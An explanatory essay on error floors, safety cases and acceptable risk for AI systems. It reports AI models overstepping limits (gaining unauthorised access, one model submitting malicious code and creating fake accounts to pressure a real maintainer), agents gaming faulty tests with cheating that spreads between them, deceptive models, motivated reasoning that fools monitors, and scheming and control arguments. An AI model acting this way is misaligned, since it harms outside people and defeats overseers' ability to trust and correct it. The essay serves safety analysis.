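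Missing information also adds to H(Y|X), and it does cause errors, as with the members who don't name their pension scheme. But the loss combines both kinds of uncertainty in one number, so nobody can calculate an error rate from it.

The loss is also an average over all text, so rare facts barely affect it. Suppose one word in 10,000 is a birthday the model does not know. Learning every one of those birthdays would reduce the average loss by only 8.51/10,000 of a bit per word. The error rate on questions about them would fall from 99.7% to zero, but a graph of the loss would barely change.

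For arbitrary facts, the singleton rate depends on the training data, so making the model larger without changing the data does not reduce the lower bound on error. More data can reduce it, but perhaps slowly. If the missing mass is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data, as it is for some distributions with many rare facts, then reducing it from 10% to 1% takes 100 times as much data.

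### Pretraining loss in 2026

Pretraining loss has recently started to fall much faster. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives OpenAI's figures for 13 models trained since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same unseen text from the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses these figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. Since February 2026 it has fallen at a rate of about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

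Perplexity is the exponential of the loss and can be thought of as the number of equally likely options the model chooses between. If the figures use natural logarithms, perplexity used to fall by about 2% a year and is now falling by about 14%.

This is a good reason to expect faster progress on errors that come from a poor model, at least in code, and to distrust error rates measured on last year's models. It is much weaker evidence about rare facts, because a company's code contains few birthdays or pension dates. A low loss also doesn't contradict the theorem about arbitrary facts, because the theorem applies to models with a small δ, and good predictors of text tend to have one.

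The figures also leave out post-training. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Lorica (2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. The experiments on abstention show that a model's error rate can also change a great deal after pretraining.

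It is unclear how long errors will keep falling at this faster rate. In a LessWrong post, *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then benefited from two years' research all at once. If that is right, part of the recent fall is catching up, and a developer who extrapolated the recent trend would be too optimistic about next year's errors.

### Unreliable answers to easy questions

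Some errors persist on questions that are neither obscure nor hard. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) presents a benchmark of questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Models from several companies get that question wrong. The benchmark measures whether a model answers correctly every time, across repeated tries and close variants of each question.

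Requiring a model to answer a question correctly on every repeated attempt is a stricter test than average accuracy. Suppose a model answers 97% of questions correctly on a single try. If it fails on the same 3% every time, it gets 97% right five times in a row. If each attempt has an independent 3% chance of failing, that falls to 86%. A developer who asks each test question only once can estimate the average error rate but can't tell which of these patterns the model follows.

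The theorem about arbitrary facts does not explain why a model miscounts the mugs in a picture, because the picture contains everything the model needs. The benchmark raises the question of whether models fail such tasks because they lack the ability or because they use it inconsistently. The answer matters to a safety case because asking several times and comparing the answers may catch errors caused by inconsistency, but a missing ability requires a better model.

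### Which errors have gone

How a failure class has changed depends largely on what caused the errors.

| Failure class | What has happened | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Misspellings, and mismatches such as "She was out of his mind" | Almost gone | Older models used too little context |
| Miscounted letters | Gone in some tests of models that reason step by step | Models process text in chunks, not letters |
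| Wrong answers about obscure facts | Far fewer, with many more abstentions | Training data rarely or never give the fact |
| Wrong answers to maths problems beyond the model's ability | Far fewer in models trained to abstain | The model can't solve the problem |
| Wrong guesses when the question leaves out something essential | Remain if the model has to answer | The input doesn't determine the answer |
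| Mistakes on easy questions, such as counting mugs in a picture | Remain in models from several companies | Missing ability, or inconsistent use of it |

Errors caused by a poor model can disappear without any loss of answers. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound for models that must choose one of C options, exactly one of which is right:

err ≥ 2(1 − 1/C) · opt(G),

where opt(G) is again the lowest rate of mistakes that any judge from the family of models G can reach. Unlike the floor for arbitrary facts, this one has no calibration term, so a developer can't lower it by making the model less calibrated. But it applies only to one family. For a trigram model choosing between "her mind" and "his mind", C is 2 and opt(G) is 1/2, so the model is wrong at least half the time. A model that reads the whole sentence belongs to a different family, whose floor for this choice can be zero.

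A reviewer can therefore ask a developer which change is supposed to remove the errors. If the errors come from a poor model, results from a better one on the same questions would support the developer's claim. If the training data lack the facts, a larger model is unlikely to help, and the developer would need more data, a database the model can query, or more abstentions.

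## Do bounds on false statements apply to dangerous actions?

Safety cases for the most capable models concern worse failures than a wrong payment date, such as an agent that destroys data or attacks another organisation's computers. It is tempting to conclude that a model that must sometimes state falsehoods must also sometimes act dangerously. The mathematics lets a reviewer test this step, because Kalai and colleagues allow any subset of plausible outputs to count as the errors, E. The reviewer can put the harmful outputs in E and the acceptable ones in V, then check whether the theorem about judging,

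err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ,

still gives a useful number.

### The theorem's conditions, applied to harm

The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors, which here means no harmful examples, but web text contains many. If 1 document in 1,000 contains malicious code, a model that matched its training text perfectly would write malicious code at that rate. This follows without a theorem, and Kalai and colleagues don't treat copied errors formally. They expect such errors to raise the pretrained model's error rate, but note that post-training reduces some of them, such as conspiracy theories.

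The term |V|/|E| is a bigger problem. A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong answers and one right one, but most requests have many harmless responses. The lower bound is at most 1 − |V|/|E|, so it is zero or negative whenever there are at least as many acceptable outputs as harmful ones. In the version with questions, a single request with many harmless responses can make the bound useless for the whole set.

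The bound is also informative only if the judge makes many mistakes. Suppose an agent has to free up space on a server, and the harmful outputs are commands that erase every disk. Such commands are easy to recognise, so suppose the judge is wrong about 1 command in 10,000. Even if harmful commands outnumbered acceptable ones by 1,000 to 1 and δ were zero, the bound would be 2/10,000 − 1/1,000, which is negative. Without the |V|/|E| term it would be only 1 in 5,000, and it would shrink as models became better at recognising such commands. Kalai and colleagues list grammar, spelling and politeness among the patterns that models can learn with few errors, and avoiding recognisably dangerous commands seems more similar to politeness than to remembering birthdays.

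Finally, the bound is useful only if the calibration error δ is small. Developers rarely let a model act on its own before post-training, which can make calibration worse. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. The theorem therefore gives no useful lower bound on how often a model takes recognisably dangerous actions. The lack of a bound is not evidence of safety, because a model may recognise that an action is dangerous and still take it.

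### When harm depends on a fact the model lacks

The bound can be large when an action's harmfulness depends on something the model has not seen. Suppose the agent on the server must either delete or keep each old file. It should delete a file if another copy exists and keep it if it is the only backup. One file in ten is the only backup, and nothing the agent can see distinguishes these files from the rest.

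Each file has exactly one right choice out of two, so the theorem for multiple-choice questions applies, even after post-training. To find opt(G), imagine a judge that sees a file and a proposed choice, which is right half the time. The best the judge can do is accept every "delete" and reject every "keep", which makes it wrong 10% of the time. With C = 2,

err ≥ 2(1 − 1/2) × 0.1 = 0.1.

So every agent makes the wrong choice for at least 10% of files, on average. But this error rate counts deleting an only backup and keeping a file nobody needs as equal mistakes. An agent that deletes everything has the lowest possible error rate, 10%, but each of its mistakes destroys an only backup. An agent that keeps everything is wrong about 90% of the files but destroys nothing. If keeping an unneeded file does 1 unit of harm and deleting an only backup does 1,000, then deleting everything does an average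 of 100 units of harm per file, more than 100 times the 0.9 units from keeping everything.

A lower bound on wrong choices is therefore not a lower bound on dangerous ones if the agent has a safe option, but it becomes one if the agent loses that option. For example, if the disk is full and the agent has to delete 1,000 of these files at once, it will destroy about 100 that are the only backup of their data, unless it can first check what is stored elsewhere.

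In medicine, sometimes no treatment is known to be safe. Suppose an unconscious patient needs an antibiotic immediately, and the hospital has only two drugs that would work. The patient's record lists an allergy to one of them but doesn't specify which, and both are equally likely. Then opt(G) is 1/2, and so is the floor on dangerous prescriptions for such patients. If 1 patient in 1,000 is in this position, the overall floor is 1 in 2,000. A hospital that tolerated only 1 dangerous prescription in 10,000 could not meet that limit by using a better model, and a doctor with the same record would face the same floor. The hospital would have to keep better allergy records or stock a third drug.

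Kalai and colleagues give two more reasons why a model may fail to separate errors from valid output. The first is that some answers are too hard to compute, such as the contents of an encrypted message. An agent without the key may be unable to tell whether an encrypted file is dangerous, though it can decline to open it. The second is that some questions differ too much from the training data. This is a serious concern for agents because they often face unfamiliar situations, but Kalai and colleagues derive no minimum error rate for such cases.

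### What an average leaves out

Even where a lower bound on dangerous actions exists, it applies to the average rate, and a safety case about catastrophes depends on the worst cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened in cybersecurity tests built by the same partner. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the open internet.

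Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have had internet access, and the fourth in a set that this search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no other case as serious. In a separate incident in July 2026, agents in a test run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* gives the total for all the models it tested, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the figure for Claude Mythos 5.

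| Runs counted | Runs with an incident | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All transcripts in Anthropic's wide scan | 4 of 481 million | 1 in 120 million |
| Cybersecurity tests in Anthropic's first search | 3 of 141,000 | 1 in 47,000 |
| One AISI challenge, several models | 10 of 122 | 1 in 12 |
| The same challenge, Mythos 5 only | 9 of 43 | 1 in 5 |

AISI and Anthropic did not count exactly the same kind of incident, so the rates are only roughly comparable. Still, the highest is about 25 million times the lowest, and the lowest would greatly understate how often incidents happen in a deployment that resembled the tests. A developer who reports an average rate needs to show that dangerous situations are as common among the cases averaged as they will be in use.

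An average also leaves out whether failures happen together. Suppose a company runs N agents, each with error rate r, and the correlation between any two agents' errors is κ. The expected number of errors is Nr whatever the correlation, but the standard deviation is

√(N · r · (1 − r) · [1 + (N − 1)κ]).

With 256 agents and an error rate of 5%, the company expects about 13 errors. If errors are independent, the standard deviation is 3.5, so 50 errors at once would be practically impossible. If κ is 0.3, the standard deviation is 31, and 50 errors would not be unusual. A system that can handle 20 simultaneous errors would be safe in the first case and unsafe in the second, even though the error rate is the same.

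### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that read each other's work can pass on bad behaviour, which makes their errors correlated. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) measured this in 17 preregistered experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems that each included a faulty test, which every correct program failed. They were instructed not to use tricks to pass a test, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by writing code that returned the wrong value the test expected.

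In the team experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' earlier submissions. These results are for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model that Vaid used most:

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No work by other agents | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, after review by an AI that rejected nearly all of them | 34% |

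In teams with an empty record, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, even though they had no example to follow. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 single agents shown that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and were not shown it.

Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat acts as permission and supplies a method that works. When the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. The drop suggests that permission matters, but since most of the copying continued, the method seems to matter too.

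To test how far cheating could spread from one agent, Vaid built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours. One planted agent always cheated and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the others 2%.

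A developer who tested agents separately would see only the 2% cheating rate, which is a poor guide to the whole network. As a rough calculation, suppose every agent has six random neighbours and cheats with a probability of 44% if at least one neighbour cheated in the previous round, and 2% otherwise. If 2% cheat at first, the rate rises to 7%, 16%, 30% and 39% in the next four rounds and settles at about 42%.

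Cheating did not spread in every case. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it could see an accepted cheat, though 84 trials without cheating show only that its cheating rate in that setting is below about 3.5%. Warnings from honest agents also helped if they came early. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one labelled as accepted in the record.

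Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the cheating rates may not hold in other settings. A lower bound on error doesn't explain the cheating, because the instructions stated the rule and the agents always had an honest option. But the experiments give companies a strong reason to test agents in the same groups they will deploy.

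### Harm that the model could recognise

AISI investigated a dangerous act by Mythos 5 and directly tested whether missing information had caused it. The act occurred during a July 2026 evaluation in which the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had given the model internet access and switched off its usual cybersecurity safeguards. In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

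During the attack, Mythos 5 described the maintainer as a simulated character. If it had lacked the relevant fact, like the agent that can't identify the only backup, supplying the fact should have stopped it. To test this, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the episode in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. On long tasks, the model continues from a summary of its earlier work. They took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. The model then resumed the task with a simulator in place of the internet. In separate runs, they asked the model whether an attack would harm a real person and whether the attack was allowed.

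After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would cause harm and was out of scope, but it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. When Järviniemi and colleagues also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Other models showed a similar gap between answers and actions, though its size depended on how the question was worded.

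Järviniemi and colleagues interpret this as motivated reasoning. When they asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often cited evidence that proved nothing, such as a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers keep. All 15 kinds of invalid argument they identified favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They suspect that training rewarded whatever conclusions let a model finish its task, but they lacked the training data to check.

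No lower bound on error predicts this failure. The theorem about judging gives a high bound only if the model can't distinguish harmful outputs from acceptable ones, and Mythos 5 could usually distinguish them when asked. Fano's inequality doesn't explain the failure either, because the extra information changed the model's answers but not its actions.

Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios to see whether the behaviour was more general. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The rate was 1% or less for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, and zero for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5.

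Those low rates are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. When GPT-5.5 held back, its written reasoning was mainly about practical obstacles, so a more capable version might go ahead. The newer Claude models' reasoning often included suspicions that they were in an alignment test, while Mythos 5's reasoning included this possibility in only 2% of runs, so the improvement may partly reflect better recognition of tests. Conversely, GPT-6 Astra's 32% may not mean that it would be dangerous on the real internet, because in 89% of runs its output included a statement that its tool results were fabricated.

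The incident also matters for layered safeguards, because a monitor that relies on the model's account of its actions can fail at the same time as the model. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic found that its monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's conduct in a similar incident because the model's mistaken reasoning made the act look legitimate. AISI's response included tighter limits on what a model under test can reach, which work regardless of the model's reasoning.

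### Arvan's argument that tests cannot establish alignment

Models that recognise tests raise a broader doubt about whether testing can show that a model is aligned. Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, argues in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* that testing never can. In Arvan's example, a model might have learned to tell people the truth, or to tell them the truth until it gains power over humanity at a certain moment and then lie. Both rules fit every observation made before that moment, as do infinitely many others. Studying the model's internal workings doesn't help, in Arvan's view, because researchers can examine it in only a tiny share of the situations it might face.

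Bayes' rule shows how much of this is right. Let S be the hypothesis that the model is scheming, meaning that it hides misaligned aims, and A the hypothesis that it is aligned. After some evidence,

odds of S against A = earlier odds × P(evidence if S) / P(evidence if A).

If both hypotheses predict the same test results, the last fraction is 1 and the tests leave the odds unchanged. So Arvan is right that good behaviour alone can't distinguish an aligned model from a perfect deceiver. But this doesn't show that the two are equally likely, or that no other evidence could distinguish them. A bridge that has stood for 50 years also fits the rule "stand until tomorrow, then fall". Engineers reject that rule because no property of steel they know of would make a bridge follow it.

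A defender of Arvan can reply that we understand language models less well than steel, and that training might well produce a deceptive model. This is fair, but it turns an argument about impossibility into one about probability. A safety case only needs to show that the risk is low enough in a stated setting, and it can rely on limits on what the model can do there.

Arvan concludes that societies will have to control AI as they control people, with police, armed forces and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad. But a model deterred by the threat of punishment behaves exactly like one that obeys only until it can escape punishment, so officials would still have to judge from limited evidence whether deterrence will keep working.

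### Greenblatt's estimate

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks evidence can lower the probability of scheming, but probably not by enough to keep the total chance of an existential catastrophe below about 0.25% over an AI company's lifetime. This estimate is for AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all intellectual work, if the company builds it by the end of 2028.

Greenblatt could imagine lowering the probability of scheming to about 3% if all the evidence were encouraging, including the model's architecture, its behaviour, and experiments on models that researchers deliberately trained to scheme. He puts the chance of getting even that far at perhaps 15%. By Bayes' rule, moving from 3% to 0.25% would take further evidence that is about 12 times as likely if the model is aligned as if it is scheming.

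The company could instead argue for control, meaning safeguards that prevent a catastrophe even if the model is scheming. If these cut the risk tenfold, from 3% to 0.3%, it would still be slightly too high. Greenblatt thinks there is roughly a 40% chance that the company couldn't achieve a tenfold reduction and stay competitive, and about a 25% chance that it couldn't achieve even a fourfold one.

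These figures are personal judgements, and other experts may start from a lower probability of scheming. Greenblatt doubts that this changes the conclusion. A starting probability a quarter as high would give 0.75% in the favourable case, still three times the limit. But the calculation assumes that a scheming model causes a catastrophe unless safeguards stop it, so it may overstate the danger from a model with little access to the outside world.

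Another reply is that earlier AI systems could speed up safety research. Greenblatt's optimistic estimate is that they would add the equivalent of six years of work. But about five of those years would come from systems powerful enough to need strong safety cases of their own, because a scheming system might sabotage the research.

The result depends heavily on how much risk a company tolerates. If the limit were 5%, a 3% chance of scheming would already be low enough. Greenblatt considers a safety case at that level more achievable, but still doubts that a company could protect such a model from theft by the most capable states in time.

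## What error rate is acceptable, and who decides?

Greenblatt's favourable estimate of a 3% chance of scheming exceeds a limit of 0.25% but falls within one of 5%. The choice between those limits can't be derived mathematically, because someone has to decide how much harm is acceptable in return for what the system does. Feakins and colleagues treat that decision as an ordinary step in safety engineering, alongside identifying and controlling hazards. Other industries use several methods to make it, and an error floor affects each method differently.

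### A fixed number

The best-known absolute target is aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, which the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance applies separately to each possible failure of a large aircraft's systems. Regulators derived this number from accident records. Serious accidents had happened about once in a million flight hours, and roughly a tenth of them came from the aircraft's systems. The regulators then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic system failures, and divided the total equally among them:

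1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000.

The target began as a description of past performance, and the figure of 100 was an openly arbitrary assumption. Less severe failures have looser limits, such as 1 in 100,000 per hour for a "major" failure.

A floor above such a target rules out relying on the model alone. Suppose a language model advises pilots ten times an hour, and its floor is one answer in a million that would be catastrophic if a pilot followed it. Such answers would come at least once in 100,000 hours on average, which is 10,000 times the target rate. More training can't bring the rate down to the target while the theorem's conditions hold, so a guard would have to stop all but 1 in 10,000 of the bad answers.

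Testing the guard to show that it does this would take as long as testing the whole system. By the rule of three, the guard would have to catch 30,000 of the model's catastrophic answers without a miss. If one in a million answers is catastrophic, the model would take 3 billion flight hours to produce that many, the same time needed to test the billion-hour target directly. Adding a guard therefore helps the safety case only if the developer can establish the guard's reliability in another way, such as by proof.

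### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law generally asks operators to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal interpreted similar words to mean that an operator must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the Health and Safety Executive suggested that a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 is intolerable for members of the public and that one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable, so ALARP matters most for risks between these limits.

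Let N be the number of answers a year, L the average harm from an error, and k a factor above 1 that makes the operator spend more than the harm is worth. A measure that lowers the error rate from r to r′ is reasonably practicable if its yearly cost is at most

k · N · L · (r − r′).

Training can't take r′ below the floor f, so the operator never has to spend more than kNL(r − f) on training.

The pension fund's test found 6 wrong dates in 5,000 answers, or 1.2 in 1,000. Suppose the floor is 1 in 1,000, the chatbot gives a million answers a year, a wrong date does £5 of harm on average, and k is 3. Further training could prevent at most 200 errors a year, or £1,000 of harm, so the fund need not spend more than £3,000 a year on it. A database check that catches 99% of the errors would prevent almost 1,200 a year, which justifies spending about £18,000. Near the floor, further training is no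 longer a practicable way to reduce errors, so other safeguards are needed.

The lower bound doesn't justify the remaining errors. If the theorem would not apply to a chatbot that could abstain or ask which scheme a member belongs to, ALARP requires the fund to estimate the cost of those measures too.

Safeguards for frontier models can be expensive. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. Whether this overhead is disproportionate depends on L, and nobody knows L to within a factor of a thousand for the most capable models.

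For example, suppose the chance of an error doing more than x pounds of damage is 1/√x, up to some maximum M. The average damage per error is then 2√M − 1, which is about £2,000 if M is £1 million and about £2 million if M is £1 trillion. In both cases, 999 errors in 1,000 do less than £1 million of damage, so a developer could study hundreds of errors and not learn which maximum applied.

In the extreme case of human extinction, if each of 8 billion lives is worth £2 million, cutting the chance of extinction by one in a billion is worth £16 million, even without counting future generations. Under ALARP, a developer could then hardly ever stop adding safeguards and deploy. A regulator could set a stopping point by forbidding deployment above one probability of catastrophe and requiring no further safeguards below a lower one. But those thresholds are absolute targets again, and ALARP doesn't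 help to choose them.

### Comparison with what people would use instead

A developer can also argue that its system makes fewer errors than whatever it replaces. A Swedish randomised trial with about 106,000 women compared AI-supported breast screening with the usual reading by two radiologists (Gommers and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening…*, The Lancet). Radiologists working with AI missed 19.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 26.2% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms.

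Both methods would have failed a target of missing at most 1 cancer in 10. But women who attend screening will get one method or the other, so the relevant comparison is between the two, and it favours the AI-supported method. The evidence is weaker for cancers that appeared between screenings. These were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The system in the trial reads images, so the theorems about text don't apply to it, but missing information limits any reader. If 15% of cancers left no visible trace on the image, both methods would miss at least 15%, and the comparison would depend on their other misses, 4.5% against 11.2%. An error floor shared by both methods doesn't affect the choice between them, but one that applies only to the model rules out a claim of "no worse" if it is higher than the alternative's error rate.

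Lee and colleagues point out that developers often have to compare AI systems with the human or automated systems they replace, because there is no agreed right answer to test against, and that many of those older systems were never formally certified. So a developer can match a baseline that was never acceptable. Total harm can also rise while the error rate falls. If a chatbot gives bad advice half as often as a human adviser did, but people ask it four times as many questions, they get twice as much bad advice.

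Comparing risk against a baseline becomes circular when companies use each other as the baseline. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) warn in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that several companies do this, which could let standards slip across the industry. Suppose five companies independently pose a 1% chance of catastrophe each. Each can truthfully say that it adds no more risk than the others, but the total chance of catastrophe is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. To address this problem, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) assesses both the risk that Anthropic's systems add to everyone else's and the risk if every developer had similar models and practices.

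### A separate limit for each kind of failure

One limit on all errors lets the common, cheap ones hide the rare, expensive ones. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose dividing failures into those with a defensible price, such as a mistaken refund, and those without one, such as a severe clinical error. The operator then chooses the system with the highest

U − λ(C + Σ pₖLₖ),

where U is the value of correctly completed requests, C is the cost of computing, retries and human review, pₖ and Lₖ are the probability and cost of each priced failure, and λ converts money into units of value. The severe failures stay out of the sum. Each has a cap instead, pₖ ≤ εₖ, and no amount of value elsewhere can make up for exceeding it.

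They subtract cost from value because dividing value by cost would reward systems that do very little very cheaply. In their example, each completed request is worth a dollar. One system completes 20% of requests at 1 cent per request, and another completes 90% at 10 cents per request. Dividing value by cost gives 20 for the first system and 9 for the second, which favours the first. Subtracting cost favours the second, with a net value of 80 cents per request against 19 cents for the first.

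With separate caps, a reviewer compares each floor with the cap for the same failure class. The pension fund's caps might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Failure class | Cap | Floor for the model alone | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong payment date | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | The model may be good enough, if tests support it |
| Disclosing another member's details | 1 in 1 million | None known | The theorems don't help either way |
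| Sending a payment to the wrong account | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 | The model can't make payments without a separate check |

An overall limit of 1 in 100 would have passed all three floors.

But the caps also have to be acceptable in total. Fifty classes with a cap of 1 in a million each could together produce a serious failure in 1 request out of 20,000. The proposal includes no method for choosing the caps. Abbas and colleagues describe five typical deployments but give the tolerated failure rates in words, from "moderate" for a research assistant to "extremely low" for severe errors by a clinical assistant.

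### What frontier developers do

Frontier developers also mostly describe acceptable risk in words rather than numbers. Stelling and colleagues assessed the safety policies of 12 companies against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many limits used terms such as "severe" with no measurable condition.

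The policies mostly depend on capability thresholds. A developer describes a dangerous ability, tests whether a model has it, and adds safeguards if it does. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rates GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which means that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI released the model in September 2026 with stronger protections. An error floor could conflict with a stated failure rate for those protections, but it can't conflict with the capability threshold, which concerns what a model can do and not how often it goes wrong.

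Anthropic goes a step further and rates the risk that remains after safeguards. These are its ratings for misalignment, the danger that a model sabotages the organisation using it or takes other seriously harmful actions of its own:

| 2026 | Rating |
|---|---|
| February | Very low but not negligible |
| April | Very low, but higher than before |
| June | Low |
| August | Low |

In April, Anthropic rated the risk "very low" in its update on a more capable model, Mythos Preview. Its June system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes the assessment as unchanged but gives it as "low" ("remains that risk is low"). In August, Anthropic presented "low" as a rise from "very low". Without numbers, an outsider can't tell whether the risk had already risen by June or the wording was just loose.

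Two sources also explain the August change differently. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi (2026), notes that the company's detailed argument still led to "very low", but that the company chose "low" because it had become less certain. Both accounts can be true, since the incidents gave Anthropic a reason to trust its argument less.

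*Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a post on LessWrong, explains how the argument works. Anthropic splits the risk into types of misalignment and treats each as a product:

risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

For misalignment that Anthropic already knows about, the three ratings are high, low and low. If "low" can mean anything from 1% to 10% of the worst case, the product of two "lows" can vary a hundredfold, from 0.01% to 1%. According to the post, one type has no rating for expected harm. Separating the factors is useful because a critic can challenge them one at a time, but verbal ratings can't be multiplied.

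A rating may also change because a developer discovers something about its past. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that this gap in filtering lasted eleven months and that Anthropic disclosed it in the August report, which also downgraded a verdict from February.

### Two reviews by METR

METR reviewed two of Anthropic's assessments of Claude Opus 4.6, the company's most capable model in February. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". It had reservations about the evidence, partly because the model might recognise when it is being tested. It also noted that Anthropic never specified how much misaligned behaviour, or what kind, would count against the claim that the model has no dangerous goals.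 In safety-case terms, there was no tolerated rate to compare the test results with.

The second review, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), concludes that the evidence was inadequate to establish a "very low" risk from automated research. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees about whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was 0.1%. Five people initially chose higher answers. Anthropic followed up with them and reported that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR recommends adding an option such as "<1%" and surveying more people.

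METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own tests and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a field of research. On the original evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed. No developer has evidence from months of public use when deciding whether to release a model, so the case for low risk may be too weak to justify release even if the risk turns out to be low.

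### The model OpenAI held back

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told reporters that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw high levels of deception in the model and a willingness to go beyond the task without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of staying within its authorised scope and one of reporting what it had done.

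According to these accounts, OpenAI set the bar at least partly by comparison with the previous model. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that OpenAI also had to balance the new model's greater persistence in completing tasks against unauthorised behaviour. The decision shows that a developer will sometimes give up a release over failure rates. But a comparison with the last model permits a high failure rate if that model's rate was high, and outsiders can't use it to predict which model OpenAI will hold back next.

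A company can keep using a model internally even if it doesn't release it. Anthropic has no plans to release its "Model 2", yet Axios reports that staff use it heavily for coding and other work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. A safety case needs a separate tolerated error rate for each of these settings.

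### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit. Article 9 requires a risk management process throughout the system's life. The provider must eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, add controls for those it can't eliminate, and bring the remaining risk, for each hazard and overall, to a level that "is judged to be acceptable". It must test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined beforehand. Article 15 requires "an appropriate level" of accuracy, and the provider must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use.

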